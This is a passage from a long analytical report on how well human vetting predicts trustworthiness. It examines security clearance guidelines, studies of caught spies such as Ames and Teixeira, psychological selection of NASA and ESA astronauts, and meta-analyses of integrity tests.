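The best Level 2 study on finances, by Oppler and colleagues in 2008, compared 2,519 federal employees' answers to questions about bankruptcies, tax liens and overdue debts with the government's records of financial misconduct at work. The reviewers counted it as support for the financial guideline. But the misconduct included failing to pay debts as well as theft and misuse of official credit cards, so the study partly tests whether people who don't pay their debts continue not to pay them. Stealing from an office account is also very different from selling secrets to a foreign government.

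With so little direct evidence, the reviewers accepted weaker support. They looked first for statistics, then for a large enough body of professional experience, and finally for an argument that seemed self-evident. ODNI's final report concluded that the guidelines were sound in structure and content, and it treated agreement among experienced security staff as an endorsement. For an earlier study, the Defense Security Research Center had similarly consulted about 300 adjudicators, judges and appeal board members, who rated the guidelines clear and easy to apply.

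This is good evidence that the guidelines are usable, but rather poor evidence that they find the right people, because adjudicators almost never learn how their decisions turned out. As in nuclear work, nobody sees what a refused applicant would have done. An adjudicator who approves someone will hear nothing for decades if that person is honest or spies without being caught. One of the outside experts ODNI consulted made the same complaint, that adjudicators need constant feedback and spying is too rare to provide it.

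In the review's sample of 4,247 background investigations opened in 2008, investigators recorded 2,039 issues of foreign influence and 846 of finances, but only one of allegiance. In a second sample of 1,437 investigations, which included what applicants had admitted in polygraph examinations, crime and drugs also produced more issues than finances. The two samples may have contained different kinds of applicants, but the likelier reason for the change is that people admit to crimes and drug use that no database contains, so what a file contains depends partly on how hard someone pressed the applicant to talk.

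The one guideline on allegiance hardly separates one applicant from another, even though disloyalty is what the government most wants to find. The directive states that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs such as support for sabotage or terrorism. Almost no applicants have done such things, or at least almost none have left evidence of them, so the government relies mostly on indirect signs such as debts and relatives.

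The executive order of 1995 requires evidence of ten positive qualities, including honesty, sound judgement and strength of character. ODNI points out that only one, citizenship, can be checked directly. In practice, adjudicators look for bad conduct and infer the good qualities from its absence. ODNI's finance paper says that research on workplaces does not support this inference, because good and bad conduct have partly different causes. An employee who never steals may still fail to report a dangerous mistake. Adjudicators can therefore use the guidelines to reject people with a bad record, but not to identify people of unusual integrity.

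The paper on foreign ties also questions the idea that people with two attachments must eventually choose between them. Many people move between identities as the situation requires, without feeling any conflict. The engineer's wife may be Chinese on the phone to her mother and American at the school gate, and her husband may be equally at ease with her family and with his employer. The reviewers therefore suggested that adjudicators look at how an applicant had handled past conflicts between attachments. That seems more informative than counting relatives, though an applicant who has never faced such a conflict would have no record to assess.

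The same paper drew its theory of deliberate wrongdoing from research on students who cheat. In one study, students' intention to behave dishonestly correlated with their dishonest behaviour at 0.52. Two studies found that students who felt a moral obligation not to cheat were less likely to intend to, even after the researchers allowed for their attitudes, the views of people around them and their confidence that they could cheat. This fits the idea that integrity is more than fear of being caught. The paper also cautions that, under this theory, past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour only while a person's motives and circumstances stay the same.

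The government could probably do better than this with data it already has. The directive requires agencies to record every clearance they grant to someone who doesn't meet the standards. Researchers could follow those people, along with others whose debts or arrests an adjudicator excused, and compare them with colleagues who had clean files. Spying is too rare to use as the outcome, but lost documents, unauthorised searches and revoked clearances are more common. The study would not cover people whom adjudicators refused, and carelessness with documents might have little to do with treason, but it would be the first real test of whether the facts in the file predict anything about security.

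### What caught spies can and cannot show

Most of what researchers know about betrayal comes from people who were caught. In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a navy communications specialist who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for about seventeen years. The Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, the following year in response to a commission on the case, according to PERSEREC's *History*. The centre's researchers have tracked Americans arrested for espionage from 1947 onward. They also drafted the 1997 clearance guidelines and the update that the president approved in 2006.

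Katherine Herbig has written several editions of the centre's espionage study. The latest, from 2017, covers 209 people. Many of the spies in her 2008 edition held no clearance, so their cases don't show how well the clearance process works. According to PERSEREC's handbook, most of the government employees who did spy had not intended to be disloyal when they joined, but turned after they had passed the vetting. In a 2002 edition, Herbig and Martin Wiskoff found that roughly a quarter of spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they first tried to spy.

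Those people had no plan to betray the country on the day they applied, so an investigator who interviewed them then could not have found one. At best she could have found weaknesses that made betrayal more likely if their lives went wrong, but many people who stayed loyal had the same weaknesses.

Researchers mention money more often than any other motive for spying. Heuer and Herbig found in 2006 that it played a part in 69 percent of cases since the late 1940s and was apparently the only motive in 56 percent. These figures support checking applicants' debts less than they seem to, because wanting money is different from having a bad credit record. Herbig found in her 2008 edition that only about 12 percent of spies had been financially irresponsible, and that between 3 and 5 percent had declared bankruptcy. She also found that money had stopped being the primary motive after 1990, so a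 guideline based on Cold War cases could lead investigators to look for the wrong kind of person.

None of these percentages can show whether the guidelines predict spying, because they come only from spies. The validity coefficient is undefined for such a group, since calculating it means dividing by the variation in who spied, which is zero. The percentages also mean little without knowing how common the same traits are among everyone else. PERSEREC's handbook reports that 20 of 24 imprisoned spies had been drinkers, but most American adults drink. The 11 who had been heavy drinkers are more suggestive, though the handbook gives no figure for loyal employees of the same age, sex and job.

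The reviewers found one study that compared spies with similar people. In a 2003 dissertation, Thompson matched 40 caught spies with 40 members of the intelligence community by sex, age, marital status, education and military status. Nineteen of the spies had financial problems such as bankruptcy, repossession or payments more than 90 days late, compared with four of the others. This is the best evidence the engineer's adjudicator has, and it suggests she is right to worry about his debts.

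Even this study does not provide a usable validity coefficient. Suppose that a share *a* of spies and a share *b* of loyal people have financial problems, that spies make up a share *p* of the group, and that a share *q* of the whole group has financial problems. The correlation between financial problems and spying is then

*r* = (*a* − *b*) × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *q*(1 − *q*)].

In Thompson's sample, half of the people are spies, and 47.5% of the spies and 10% of the others have debts. This gives a correlation of 0.41 between debt and spying, which would be impressive for any selection test, but it depends on the equal split that Thompson chose. If one cleared person in 10,000 were a spy and the two percentages stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.01. Debt would still be nearly five times as common among spies, but an adjudicator could learn very little from a person's debts about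 whether he was a spy.

Thompson gathered the information after the spies had been caught, so some of the 19 may have got into financial trouble years after they passed their vetting. The group also includes only spies who were caught. Spies who pay their bills and live modestly may be harder to catch, in which case the study would exaggerate the link between debt and espionage.

### Predictions and verdicts

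The difference between spies and applicants is even larger for allegiance. Of the 37 spies caught between 1990 and 2007, Herbig classed 46 percent as having an allegiance to another country or cause. Among 1,084 applicants whose investigations the reviewers analysed, none had a significant allegiance issue. These figures do not by themselves show that an allegiance check could have stopped nearly half of the spies.

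This doesn't follow, as ODNI's paper explains, because Herbig's figures do not show whether anybody could have known about those allegiances when the spies applied. Some of the evidence may have come from the spying itself. A check of people who already hold clearances might uncover such evidence, and the paper accepts that as many as 46 percent of these spies could in principle have lost their clearances that way. But the check would then be "in effect a verdict" on something a person had already done, rather than a prediction of what he was going to do.

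A verdict on whether someone has betrayed a trust is much easier to reach than a prediction of whether they will. To predict, an adjudicator must guess how a person will respond to temptations that may never come. To reach a verdict, investigators need evidence of an act, such as a secret bank account or a copied file, and that evidence exists once the betrayal has begun. They can still accuse innocent people, and the paper warns that nobody knows how many loyal employees an allegiance check would flag. Some of the harm has also usually been done by then, and although an intelligence agency can sometimes survive it, the owner of a launch key might not.

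The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances roughly every five years, and those with Secret clearances every ten. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these reviews with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for everyone enrolled and send an alert when something new appears, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. An official checks that the alert concerns the right person, and an adjudicator can then reopen the case. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people, in an early version of continuous vetting.

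Continuous vetting is a clear improvement for detecting trouble that creates a record. If the engineer stopped his repayments a year after getting his clearance, an alert could reach his employer within weeks instead of years. Continuous vetting also makes sense given the finding that most spies turned after they were hired. But an arrest or a debt is only a sign of possible trouble, and someone who is angry at his boss or flattered by a foreign admirer may leave no record. Employees must report certain changes in their lives, such as foreign contacts, but a person who has decided to betray his employer is the least likely to report them.

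Computers now make some initial decisions too. PERSEREC developed an automated system that approves straightforward cases, and credits it with making decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent. Consistency benefits applicants, whose outcome should not depend on which adjudicator opens the file. But it does not make the underlying rule more accurate, and a computer that passes applicants because it finds nothing against them relies entirely on the inference that the finance paper rejected.

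### Ames and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He had joined the agency more than twenty years earlier, and nothing suggests he joined to spy. By 1985 he was going through a divorce and worrying about debt. He betrayed many of the CIA's Soviet agents, and at least ten were executed. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

Aldrich Ames's colleagues knew that he was careless and drank too much. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. PERSEREC's handbook describes a softball game between the CIA and the FBI at which he got so drunk that someone had to drive him home, and he left behind his jacket, his CIA badge and notes on a classified meeting. At a meeting with foreign officials, he made inappropriate remarks about CIA operations and passed out at the table. Under the present guidelines,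 an adjudicator could have taken away his clearance for alcohol alone. That would have been the right result, but the reason would have had little to do with treason, and the same rule would have removed many loyal officers who drank.

In 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000 a year. A colleague reported his sudden wealth that autumn, but the inquiry into his finances moved slowly, and the CIA too readily believed that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. He also passed two polygraph examinations while he was spying. For more than four years before his arrest, the agency had information that could have exposed him. The directive lists unexplained wealth as a financial concern alongside debt, so the guideline covers people who may already have spied for money as well as those with a financial motive to do so.

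Jack Teixeira fits the usual picture of a spy much less well. He maintained computer systems as a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and got a Top Secret clearance in 2021. In 2022 he started posting classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, for friends in an online chat group. He seems mainly to have wanted to impress people, and he wasn't working for a foreign government or selling anything. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge later sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

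In 2018, before he enlisted, his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talking about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police then refused him a firearms licence. According to prosecutors, he later cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to grant him one. It is hard to say how much weight an adjudicator should have given the school incident. The guidelines reasonably give less weight to what people do when they are young, since many teenagers who say alarming things become harmless adults, and violent talk is not an obvious sign that someone will leak intelligence reports.

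His later conduct needed much less interpretation. In September 2022 his superiors found him taking notes on classified intelligence, and the next month they ordered him to stop looking into material that he didn't need for his job. In January 2023 someone saw him doing it again. The directive lists viewing protected information beyond one's need to know as a possible reason to withdraw a clearance, but he kept his access. The Defense Department's continuous vetting presumably covered him by then, but he had no arrests or unpaid debts for its automated checks to find.

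The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that several people in the unit had known about his behaviour and deliberately failed to report all of it to security officials, some because they feared that the officials would overreact. The unit had also not received the results of his background investigation, so the people who watched him at work did not know about the school incident. The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leaks by several months. It would not have prevented them, because he had begun posting secrets before anyone noticed the notes.

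## Selecting astronauts for suitability

An adjudicator can clear every applicant who seems an acceptable risk, but a space agency has only about ten places for thousands of healthy, law-abiding applicants. Rejecting the dangerous ones barely shortens the list, so the agency must also decide who would do the work best and be tolerable company in a small cabin for six months. Selectors call this quality suitability. A suitable astronaut is not necessarily honest, and astronaut selection was not designed to identify people who would abuse power when unobserved.

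### From screening for illness to ranking the healthy

NASA set psychological requirements for its first astronauts in 1958. *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts* (Holland, 2000) reports that for many years afterwards, psychological selection consisted only of psychiatrists screening for mental illness. That was reasonable when flights lasted hours or days, but astronauts spending months on the International Space Station needed more than the absence of mental illness. NASA therefore added a second step. After psychiatrists reject anyone with a disqualifying disorder, psychologists rate the remaining applicants on how well they are likely to adapt and perform. *Astronaut Selection and Potential Risk Management* (Kim, 2024) dates the standard form of the psychiatric evaluation to 1989.

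The second part had little influence for a long time. The NASA Astronaut Health Care System Review Committee, a panel of outside experts, mostly doctors, examined the astronauts' health care. Its *Report to the Administrator* (2007) describes the psychological ratings as "rarely and inconsistently used" in choosing astronauts. Psychiatrists also disqualified hardly anyone. The selection board presumably relied on careers, medical results and its own interviews.

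NASA then gave psychologists a larger role. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Astronaut Corps* (2010), a working group recommended ten changes, and the agency made eight of them before choosing its 2009 class. A psychologist joined the board's interviews and its final discussion, and two behavioural specialists rated each applicant on scales with defined points. One of the two changes NASA did not make was a new job analysis to check whether the ten attributes it sought were the right ones. The agency's head of space medicine said the work had not changed enough to need one. But the shuttle was about to retire, and NASA was looking for people suited to much longer flights.

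### The 2009 round

*NASA Astronaut Selection 2009* reports that NASA received 3,535 applications for the 2009 round. NASA invited 123 applicants to Houston for a first interview with the selection board, a medical review and psychological tests. It called back 48 of them for medical testing, further behavioural assessments and a second interview, and chose nine, or one applicant in 393. In 2025, it chose 10 people from more than 8,000 applicants, about one in 800 (NASA, 2025).

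Psychologists had less influence on the result than these ratios suggest. NASA turned away 3,412 of the 2009 applicants, nearly 97 percent, before any of them took a psychological test. The tests and interviews helped to choose nine people out of the remaining 123, or about one in 14. A class can also look more selective just because more people applied. More than 18,300 people applied in 2016, but extra applicants with no chance of selection would not have made the successful candidates any better.

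### What selectors look for

*Psychometric Personality Differences Between Candidates in Astronaut Selection* (Mittelstädt, Pecena and colleagues, 2016) describes how the European Space Agency (ESA) selected astronauts in 2008 and 2009. ESA gave 902 candidates a series of aptitude tests, each with a minimum score. The 192 who passed went on to an assessment centre, where selectors watched them do set exercises, and then to interviews. A panel of an astronaut, a personnel officer and two psychologists rated each of them from 1 to 9. The 46 who scored at least 7 went on to a medical examination.

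NASA's procedure in 2007 included four to six hours of standardised psychological tests and two interviews of two hours each, according to SpaceRef's *NASA JSC Internal Assessment of Medical Practices after Nowak Incident* (2007). The two agencies assess some of the same qualities in different ways:

| Quality | How selectors assess it |
|---|---|
| Memory, attention, spatial ability, mental arithmetic, coordination, doing several tasks at once | Aptitude tests with a minimum score on each (ESA) |
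| Command of English | A language test with a minimum score (ESA) |
| Communication and teamwork | Assessment-centre exercises (ESA); written tests of sociability and teamwork (NASA) |
| Motivation for this particular job | Individual and panel interviews (ESA) |
| Freedom from mental illness | Standardised tests and a psychiatrist's interview (NASA) |
| Control of anger, and the family's feelings about flying | A rating of fitness for flying that the armed forces also use (NASA) |
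| Suitability for short or long flights | A panel's judgement on all test and interview results (NASA) |

Researchers have not settled which personality suits astronauts best. *Exploring Similarities Across the Space and Theater Industries*, a comparison of astronauts with actors, lists openness to experience, emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness among the traits that agencies want. But studies of serving astronauts have linked low openness to better ratings from colleagues and supervisors, and some Antarctic studies have found that less conscientious people did better over the winter. *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments* reports one suggested reason, which is that driven people become depressed when a confined place gives them too little to achieve. A trait that helps someone excel as a test pilot might therefore make them a poor companion on a three-year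 trip to Mars.

### What the validity studies compared

Most validity studies of astronaut selection have used selectors' opinions as the criterion. Musson, Sandal and Helmreich (2004), in *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection*, analysed questionnaires that 259 finalists for NASA's astronaut corps had completed between 1989 and 1995. All of them answered one on ambition and dealing with other people, and 147 also answered a short test of the "Big Five" traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness). The 63 finalists NASA chose did not differ from the 196 it rejected on either questionnaire.

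Personality may still matter to being an astronaut despite this result. The study tested only whether personality predicted the board's choice, and the board may have ignored it, as the 2007 committee's finding suggests. The finalists were also more alike than most people, since they were already calmer, more agreeable and more conscientious than average. Even so, Musson and colleagues found among them the three groups that earlier researchers had identified in airline pilots and called the "right stuff", the "wrong stuff" and "no stuff". The earlier stages of selection had evidently not removed the candidates with less promising profiles.

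*Selecting Astronauts for Long-Duration Space Missions* (Galarza and Holland, 1999) describes an attempt by NASA psychologists to validate an improved set of tests. Scores on various personality and life-history scales were related to experts' and interviewers' ratings of the skills needed on long missions. This is useful evidence that the tests and the raters assessed similar qualities, but both could have reflected the same mistakes about what makes a good crew member.

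Mittelstädt and colleagues also compared candidates' personality scores with the selection panel's ratings, which ran from 1 to 9. Achievement motivation correlated with the ratings at 0.19 and physical vitality at 0.18, so even the stronger of the two accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in the ratings. Mittelstädt and colleagues call the effects small and point out that the candidates were a highly selected group.

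Even those correlations may overstate how closely the questionnaires relate to the panel's score. The researchers compared the score with 46 measures: 11 scales from a German aerospace questionnaire, the Big Five and 30 narrower traits. Three of the correlations were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but about two would be expected to be significant by chance if none of the measures were related to the score.

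The candidates who failed the aptitude tests differed more clearly from those the panel eventually recommended. Their neuroticism scores averaged 49.8, against 41.6, a gap of about half a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average). Mittelstädt and colleagues suspect that nerves hurt some people's performance in an examination that most could take only once. Performing worse because of nerves is arguably a fair reason to reject an astronaut, but it has nothing to do with character.

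*Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose et al., 1994) is the closest thing to a study of performance on the job. It compared the personality scores of 65 NASA astronauts with ratings of their effectiveness. The more effective astronauts tended to be agreeable, and less egotistical, less impatient and less open to new ideas. They also scored higher on scales for being subordinate and gullible.

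The relationships between traits and effectiveness were nonlinear. Astronauts with high scores on undesirable traits such as impatience appeared at every level of effectiveness, while those with low scores appeared only among the most effective. A patient candidate was therefore likely to be effective, but impatience did little to predict how a candidate would perform. If this holds generally, the tests are better for identifying suitable candidates (selecting in) than for ruling out unsuitable ones (selecting out).

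The finding about subordinate and gullible people is more troubling for anyone choosing a mind to hold power alone, because an astronaut selected for deference might be worse than their colleagues at resisting bad advice and flattery.

Newer research in orbit is very small in scale. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* followed twelve men who spent 168 to 215 days on the station and answered questionnaires about their values and tensions in the crew. The answers could help explain why crews quarrel, but the study did not test whether scores at selection predict conduct in flight. A 2023 review, *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration*, still calls the data on individual differences "relatively limited in a predictive sense".

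### A good test can look like a poor one

Range restriction would make the evidence hard to interpret even if every astronaut agreed to publish their scores. Suppose 1,000 candidates take a teamwork test, and all of them fly and get a rating from their crewmates. Test scores and ratings both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.5, which would be an excellent result. On average, candidates who score ten points higher on the test get ratings five points higher. Factors the test doesn't measure, such as health, luck and the other people in the crew, add further variation to the ratings, with a standard deviation of 8.66 points.

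Now suppose the agency flies only the 100 candidates with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, these are the people above about 63, and their scores have a standard deviation of only 4.11. Differences in test score now spread their ratings by just 2.06 points, while everything else still spreads them by 8.66. The total spread is √(2.06² + 8.66²), or 8.90, and the correlation is 2.06 / 8.90, or about 0.23. In general, if the correlation among all candidates is *r*, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the test scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation among the people selected is

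*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

The test is as good as before, and the 100 people it picked would average about 59 in the ratings instead of 50. But a researcher who saw only those 100 would think the test mediocre, and with fewer people she might find no relationship between test scores and ratings. After 2007, NASA's staff put the selection ratings of 53 astronauts into a database and compared them with ratings of performance. In a group of 53, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.23 more often than not.

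Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the original correlation, but only if they know how widely the scores varied before selection. They don't know this for NASA, because most applicants never take the tests. The formula also assumes that the agency selected on the test alone, but NASA's board considers interviews and careers too.

Managers make a second selection when they choose which astronauts fly. *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose et al., 1993) found that flight assignments were associated mainly with seniority and peer ratings of competence. Ratings of how easy an astronaut was to live with made no difference. Studies of performance in orbit therefore cover only people who passed two selections with partly different standards.

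NASA has recruited 370 astronaut candidates since 1959, under several selection systems. Its inspector general reported in 2010 that the agency could not yet say whether the new psychological ratings had helped, because up to eight years can pass between hiring someone and the end of their first long mission. The class of nine was also too small to show whether the ratings worked, since with an observed correlation of 0.3 among nine people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.80.

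Confidentiality is also a serious obstacle to research because there are so few astronauts. If a study reported that a woman who commanded the station on her third flight had quarrelled with her crew, readers in the field would know who she was. The study of twelve men on the station did not even name the agencies they worked for. Mittelstädt and colleagues consider ESA's astronauts too few for reliable statistics and too easy to identify, and they recommend using simulations instead.

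All these studies have a more basic limitation as guides to choosing someone to hold extreme power. They measured who was selected, how effective astronauts were and how well they got on with others, but none recorded whether an astronaut lied, stole or misused authority. Even if a personality test predicted crewmates' ratings perfectly, it would need separate evidence that it predicted honesty, which is what the tests employers give to cashiers are designed to predict.

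### The case for the selectors

Astronaut selection has a strong record. A National Academies report found that neither NASA nor its foreign partners had documented a behavioural problem serious enough to compromise a mission, though it noted that some may have come close. It also cited a claim that three Soviet missions ended early for partly psychological reasons. Most random groups of adults would surely have done worse than astronauts at flying dangerous vehicles, repairing them in orbit and living for months with people they didn't choose.

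It is harder to say how much of this comes from the psychological tests. *Astronaut Candidate, Candidate-Like, and Undergraduate Subjects Compared on Retention and Transfer* (Kole, Barshi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 11 astronaut candidates, 9 people of similar age, education and health, and 26 students learned memory and typing tasks and were tested over about 500 days. Both the astronaut candidates and the nine similar people, whom NASA had not selected, did better than the students. The tasks were narrow and the groups small, but the result fits the possibility that education and experience account for much of what makes astronauts impressive.

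Selectors can judge candidates over years of training instead of relying on a few hours of tests. A new candidate trains for nearly two years before becoming eligible to fly, and around 2010 astronauts trained for an average of six years before a shuttle flight and eight before a mission to the space station. Instructors and colleagues see them tired, cold, bored and getting things wrong, in simulators, on wilderness expeditions and in undersea habitats. They have many chances to notice if someone bullies weaker teammates or hides mistakes. Rose and colleagues found in 1993 that ratings by peers and supervisors were reliable, which suggests that long acquaintance produces stable judgements.

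But astronauts in training, like missile officers on duty, know they are being watched, and they badly want to fly, so their good conduct is weaker evidence of what they would do alone. Observation also helps only if observers report what they see and somebody acts on it. Several senior flight surgeons told the 2007 committee that managers had disregarded their warnings about astronauts' fitness, and said they had become less likely to give such warnings.

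### Lisa Nowak

NASA selected Lisa Nowak, a navy officer and test pilot, in 1996. In July 2006 she flew on the shuttle Discovery and operated its robotic arm, and NASA (2007) described her performance as excellent. On 5 February 2007 police in Orlando arrested her. *Nowak case prompts NASA to conduct internal review* (Harwood, 2007) reported that she had driven across the country to confront an Air Force captain whom she saw as a romantic rival, and had attacked her with pepper spray. Nowak later pleaded guilty to burglary and battery.

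The Johnson Space Center, where she worked, searched its records and interviewed her colleagues. In the internal review, which SpaceRef published, her colleagues described her as private, organised and very capable. Some remembered her being rude to workers at an event in New York in October 2006. A couple said she was a little disappointed that December when another astronaut got a place on a flight instead of her. A few thought she seemed stressed after her mission and missed her family. None could think of a warning sign they had overlooked, and the centre concluded that nothing could have predicted what happened.

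That conclusion depends on the quality of the records. The NASA Astronaut Health Care System Review Committee found that after selection, astronauts had no further psychological evaluation unless they joined a long mission. Nowak's mission was short. The chief of the astronaut office was supposed to write more than 100 appraisals a year, and many astronauts went for years without one. Nobody the committee interviewed knew of an astronaut who had ever sought mental health care. With about a hundred people in a stressful job, those who needed help probably avoided asking for it or hid that they had asked.

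The committee also heard that two astronauts had been so drunk before a flight that doctors or crewmates raised concerns, but were still allowed to fly. NASA's safety office investigated and found no evidence that this had happened. Either the stories were wrong, or people told outside doctors things they would not tell NASA.

Even regular checks depend on what people are willing to admit. In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, a crew answered questionnaires throughout a simulated journey to Mars. Only one man reported symptoms of depression, and he also had the crew's lowest score on a scale that measures the wish to make a good impression. He may have been the only one depressed, or he may have been the most candid.

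Nowak's arrest is weak evidence against NASA's astronaut selection. NASA had chosen her more than ten years earlier, and she had done well at the work it selected her for. No interview in 1996 could have revealed how she would react to a relationship that did not yet exist. The committee said that neither initial screening nor repeated evaluation can predict a future "act of passion", though both can identify people at increased risk.

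The arrest counts somewhat more against the monitoring, because NASA was not regularly checking her psychological state. A yearly conversation with a psychologist might have revealed her distress in time for someone to help. She might equally have appeared calm and hidden it, because she wanted another flight. NASA introduced yearly behavioural evaluations in 2009, which seems right whether or not they would have helped her.

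The committee also wanted astronauts to join a formal reliability programme like the military's, which requires members to report every illness and medicine. But NASA's version required only background checks, and the agency suspended it in 2009. NASA instead added a statement to a yearly form, in which astronauts acknowledge that they must report any outside medical or mental health care.

The Nowak case is strongest as evidence that someone who performs superbly under pressure may not be sound in the rest of life. In January 2007 Nowak would have been a plausible candidate for almost any position of trust. She had a distinguished military career, had passed one of the most competitive selections in the world, and had just done well on a dangerous mission in front of her colleagues. This was evidence of her competence and reliability at work, but not of how she would behave on leave, in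 distress, with nobody from NASA present.

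## Measuring honesty with integrity tests

Shops try to measure whether job applicants are honest, because a dishonest cashier can take money every day. Many employers give applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire that is supposed to predict counterproductive work behaviour, meaning theft, absence, sabotage, rule-breaking and similar acts against an employer or colleagues. This is closer to trustworthiness than anything that commanders or astronaut selectors measure, and neither NASA nor ESA tried to measure its candidates' honesty. Researchers have compared integrity test scores with people's conduct hundreds of times, but nobody seems to have publicly done the same for nuclear certification or security clearances.

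### Overt and personality-based tests

Overt tests contain direct questions about dishonesty. Some cover only attitudes to theft, while others include questions about what the applicant has stolen. Personality-based tests contain questions about traits such as dependability and sociability, and an applicant may not realise that the employer is interested in honesty. These invented items show the difference:

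| Item | Kind of test | Answer that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Most people would keep the extra change if a cashier miscounted." | Overt | Agree |
| "A worker who takes home a box of pens should lose his job." | Overt | Disagree |
| "What is the total value of the goods you have taken from employers?" | Overt | A large sum |
| "I often act before I think." | Personality-based | Agree |
| "I was rarely in trouble at school." | Personality-based | Disagree |

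A scorer typically gives points for each answer, adds them up and compares the total with those of other applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 58 points on a test where the average is 62 and the standard deviation is 8. She is half a standard deviation below average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, she has done better than about 31 percent of applicants. She would narrowly pass if the employer rejects the lowest 30 percent.

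The attitude questions in overt tests rely on the idea that thieves consider theft common and excusable. This is plausible, but an honest person may also believe that theft is common, as a retired store detective might after years of catching thieves. Personality-based tests rely on the idea that people who steal tend to be irresponsible in other ways too. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) suspect that both kinds of test mainly measure conscientiousness, which includes dependability, carefulness and responsibility.

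Integrity test scores are almost unrelated to intelligence. In the studies that Ones and colleagues cite, correlations between integrity and ability scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.07. An organisation that selects for ability, as space agencies do, should therefore not expect its recruits to be more honest as a result.

### The dispute over job performance

PERSEREC, the Defense Department centre that studies spies, commissioned the 1992 report. Ones and colleagues contacted the publishers of every integrity test they could find and pooled 665 validity coefficients from more than 180 studies and other sources. About three quarters of the coefficients came from service industries, especially retail. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) presents the results.

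The best-known result from Ones and colleagues is that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance, rather than honesty, with a validity of 0.41. The ratings partly reflect honesty, since employees who steal or skip shifts tend to be bad employees, but they also reflect speed, skill and whether the supervisor likes the employee. The figure comes from 23 coefficients, covering 6,674 people, in studies that tested applicants and collected the ratings later. Ones and colleagues reasonably preferred these predictive studies to concurrent ones, which collect scores and ratings at about the same time, usually from people who already have the job.

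Nearly two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, with stricter rules for including studies. They were responding to concerns that much of the evidence was unpublished, came from the companies selling the tests, and lacked rigour. From 104 studies, they estimated the validity for job performance at 0.15, or 0.18 after correcting for range restriction.

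Both teams adjusted the correlations they had observed. The first adjustment deals with unreliable ratings. If two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, even a perfect test cannot correlate perfectly with their ratings, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. The second reverses range restriction, the effect that made the astronauts' teamwork test look mediocre. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, trace the steps for predictive studies of applicants:

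| | Observed correlation | After correcting for unreliable ratings | After also correcting for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The observed correlations differ by a factor of more than two before any adjustment, and the adjustments multiply both by about 1.6. The disagreement must therefore come from which studies each team included or how it coded them, not from the adjustments.

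One possible cause is who ran the studies. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity for job performance of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Publishers may have withheld disappointing results, or they may have run better studies and used the tests as intended. In 1992, Ones and colleagues had checked for a related problem and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a coefficient's size and whether it had been published. But this does not rule out selective reporting, because publishers can choose their best results for journals as well as for marketing. Ones and colleagues also relied heavily on the publishers. They calculated 126 of the coefficients from data that publishers or test authors had sent them, and asked the publishers for clarification when their two coders disagreed.

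In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) rejected the new estimates as inaccurate and unreliable. They objected that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used only part of the available data, had often counted scales that were not integrity tests, and had made mistakes in correcting for range restriction. They also argued that a gap between publishers' and other people's studies does not prove bias, since other explanations are possible and even likely. The objection about irrelevant scales could be serious, because including them would probably lower the average.

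Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) also replied for the publishers in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, complaining of coding errors and of the implication that publishers produce biased research. They also objected that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had left out several kinds of evidence, such as comparisons of contrasting groups (for example, criminals and other people) and studies of whole workplaces (for example, a company's losses before and after it adopts a test). This objection is weaker, because Ones and colleagues had themselves written in 1992 that neither of these is convincing evidence on its own that a test works for selection. A shop worried enough about theft to buy a test may also install cameras in the same month, and the cameras could be what reduces its losses.

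In 2022, Sackett and colleagues re-examined the standard validity estimates for many selection methods. They found that earlier researchers had often corrected too much for range restriction, especially in concurrent studies, where there is usually little of it. Reducing the correction lowered the estimate for cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. Estimates for integrity tests were less affected, because both teams had applied the correction to predictive studies, where it is appropriate. Sackett and colleagues raised the estimate by Ones and colleagues from 0.41 to 0.44, because employers had probably not selected people on integrity scores alone, which calls for a different formula.

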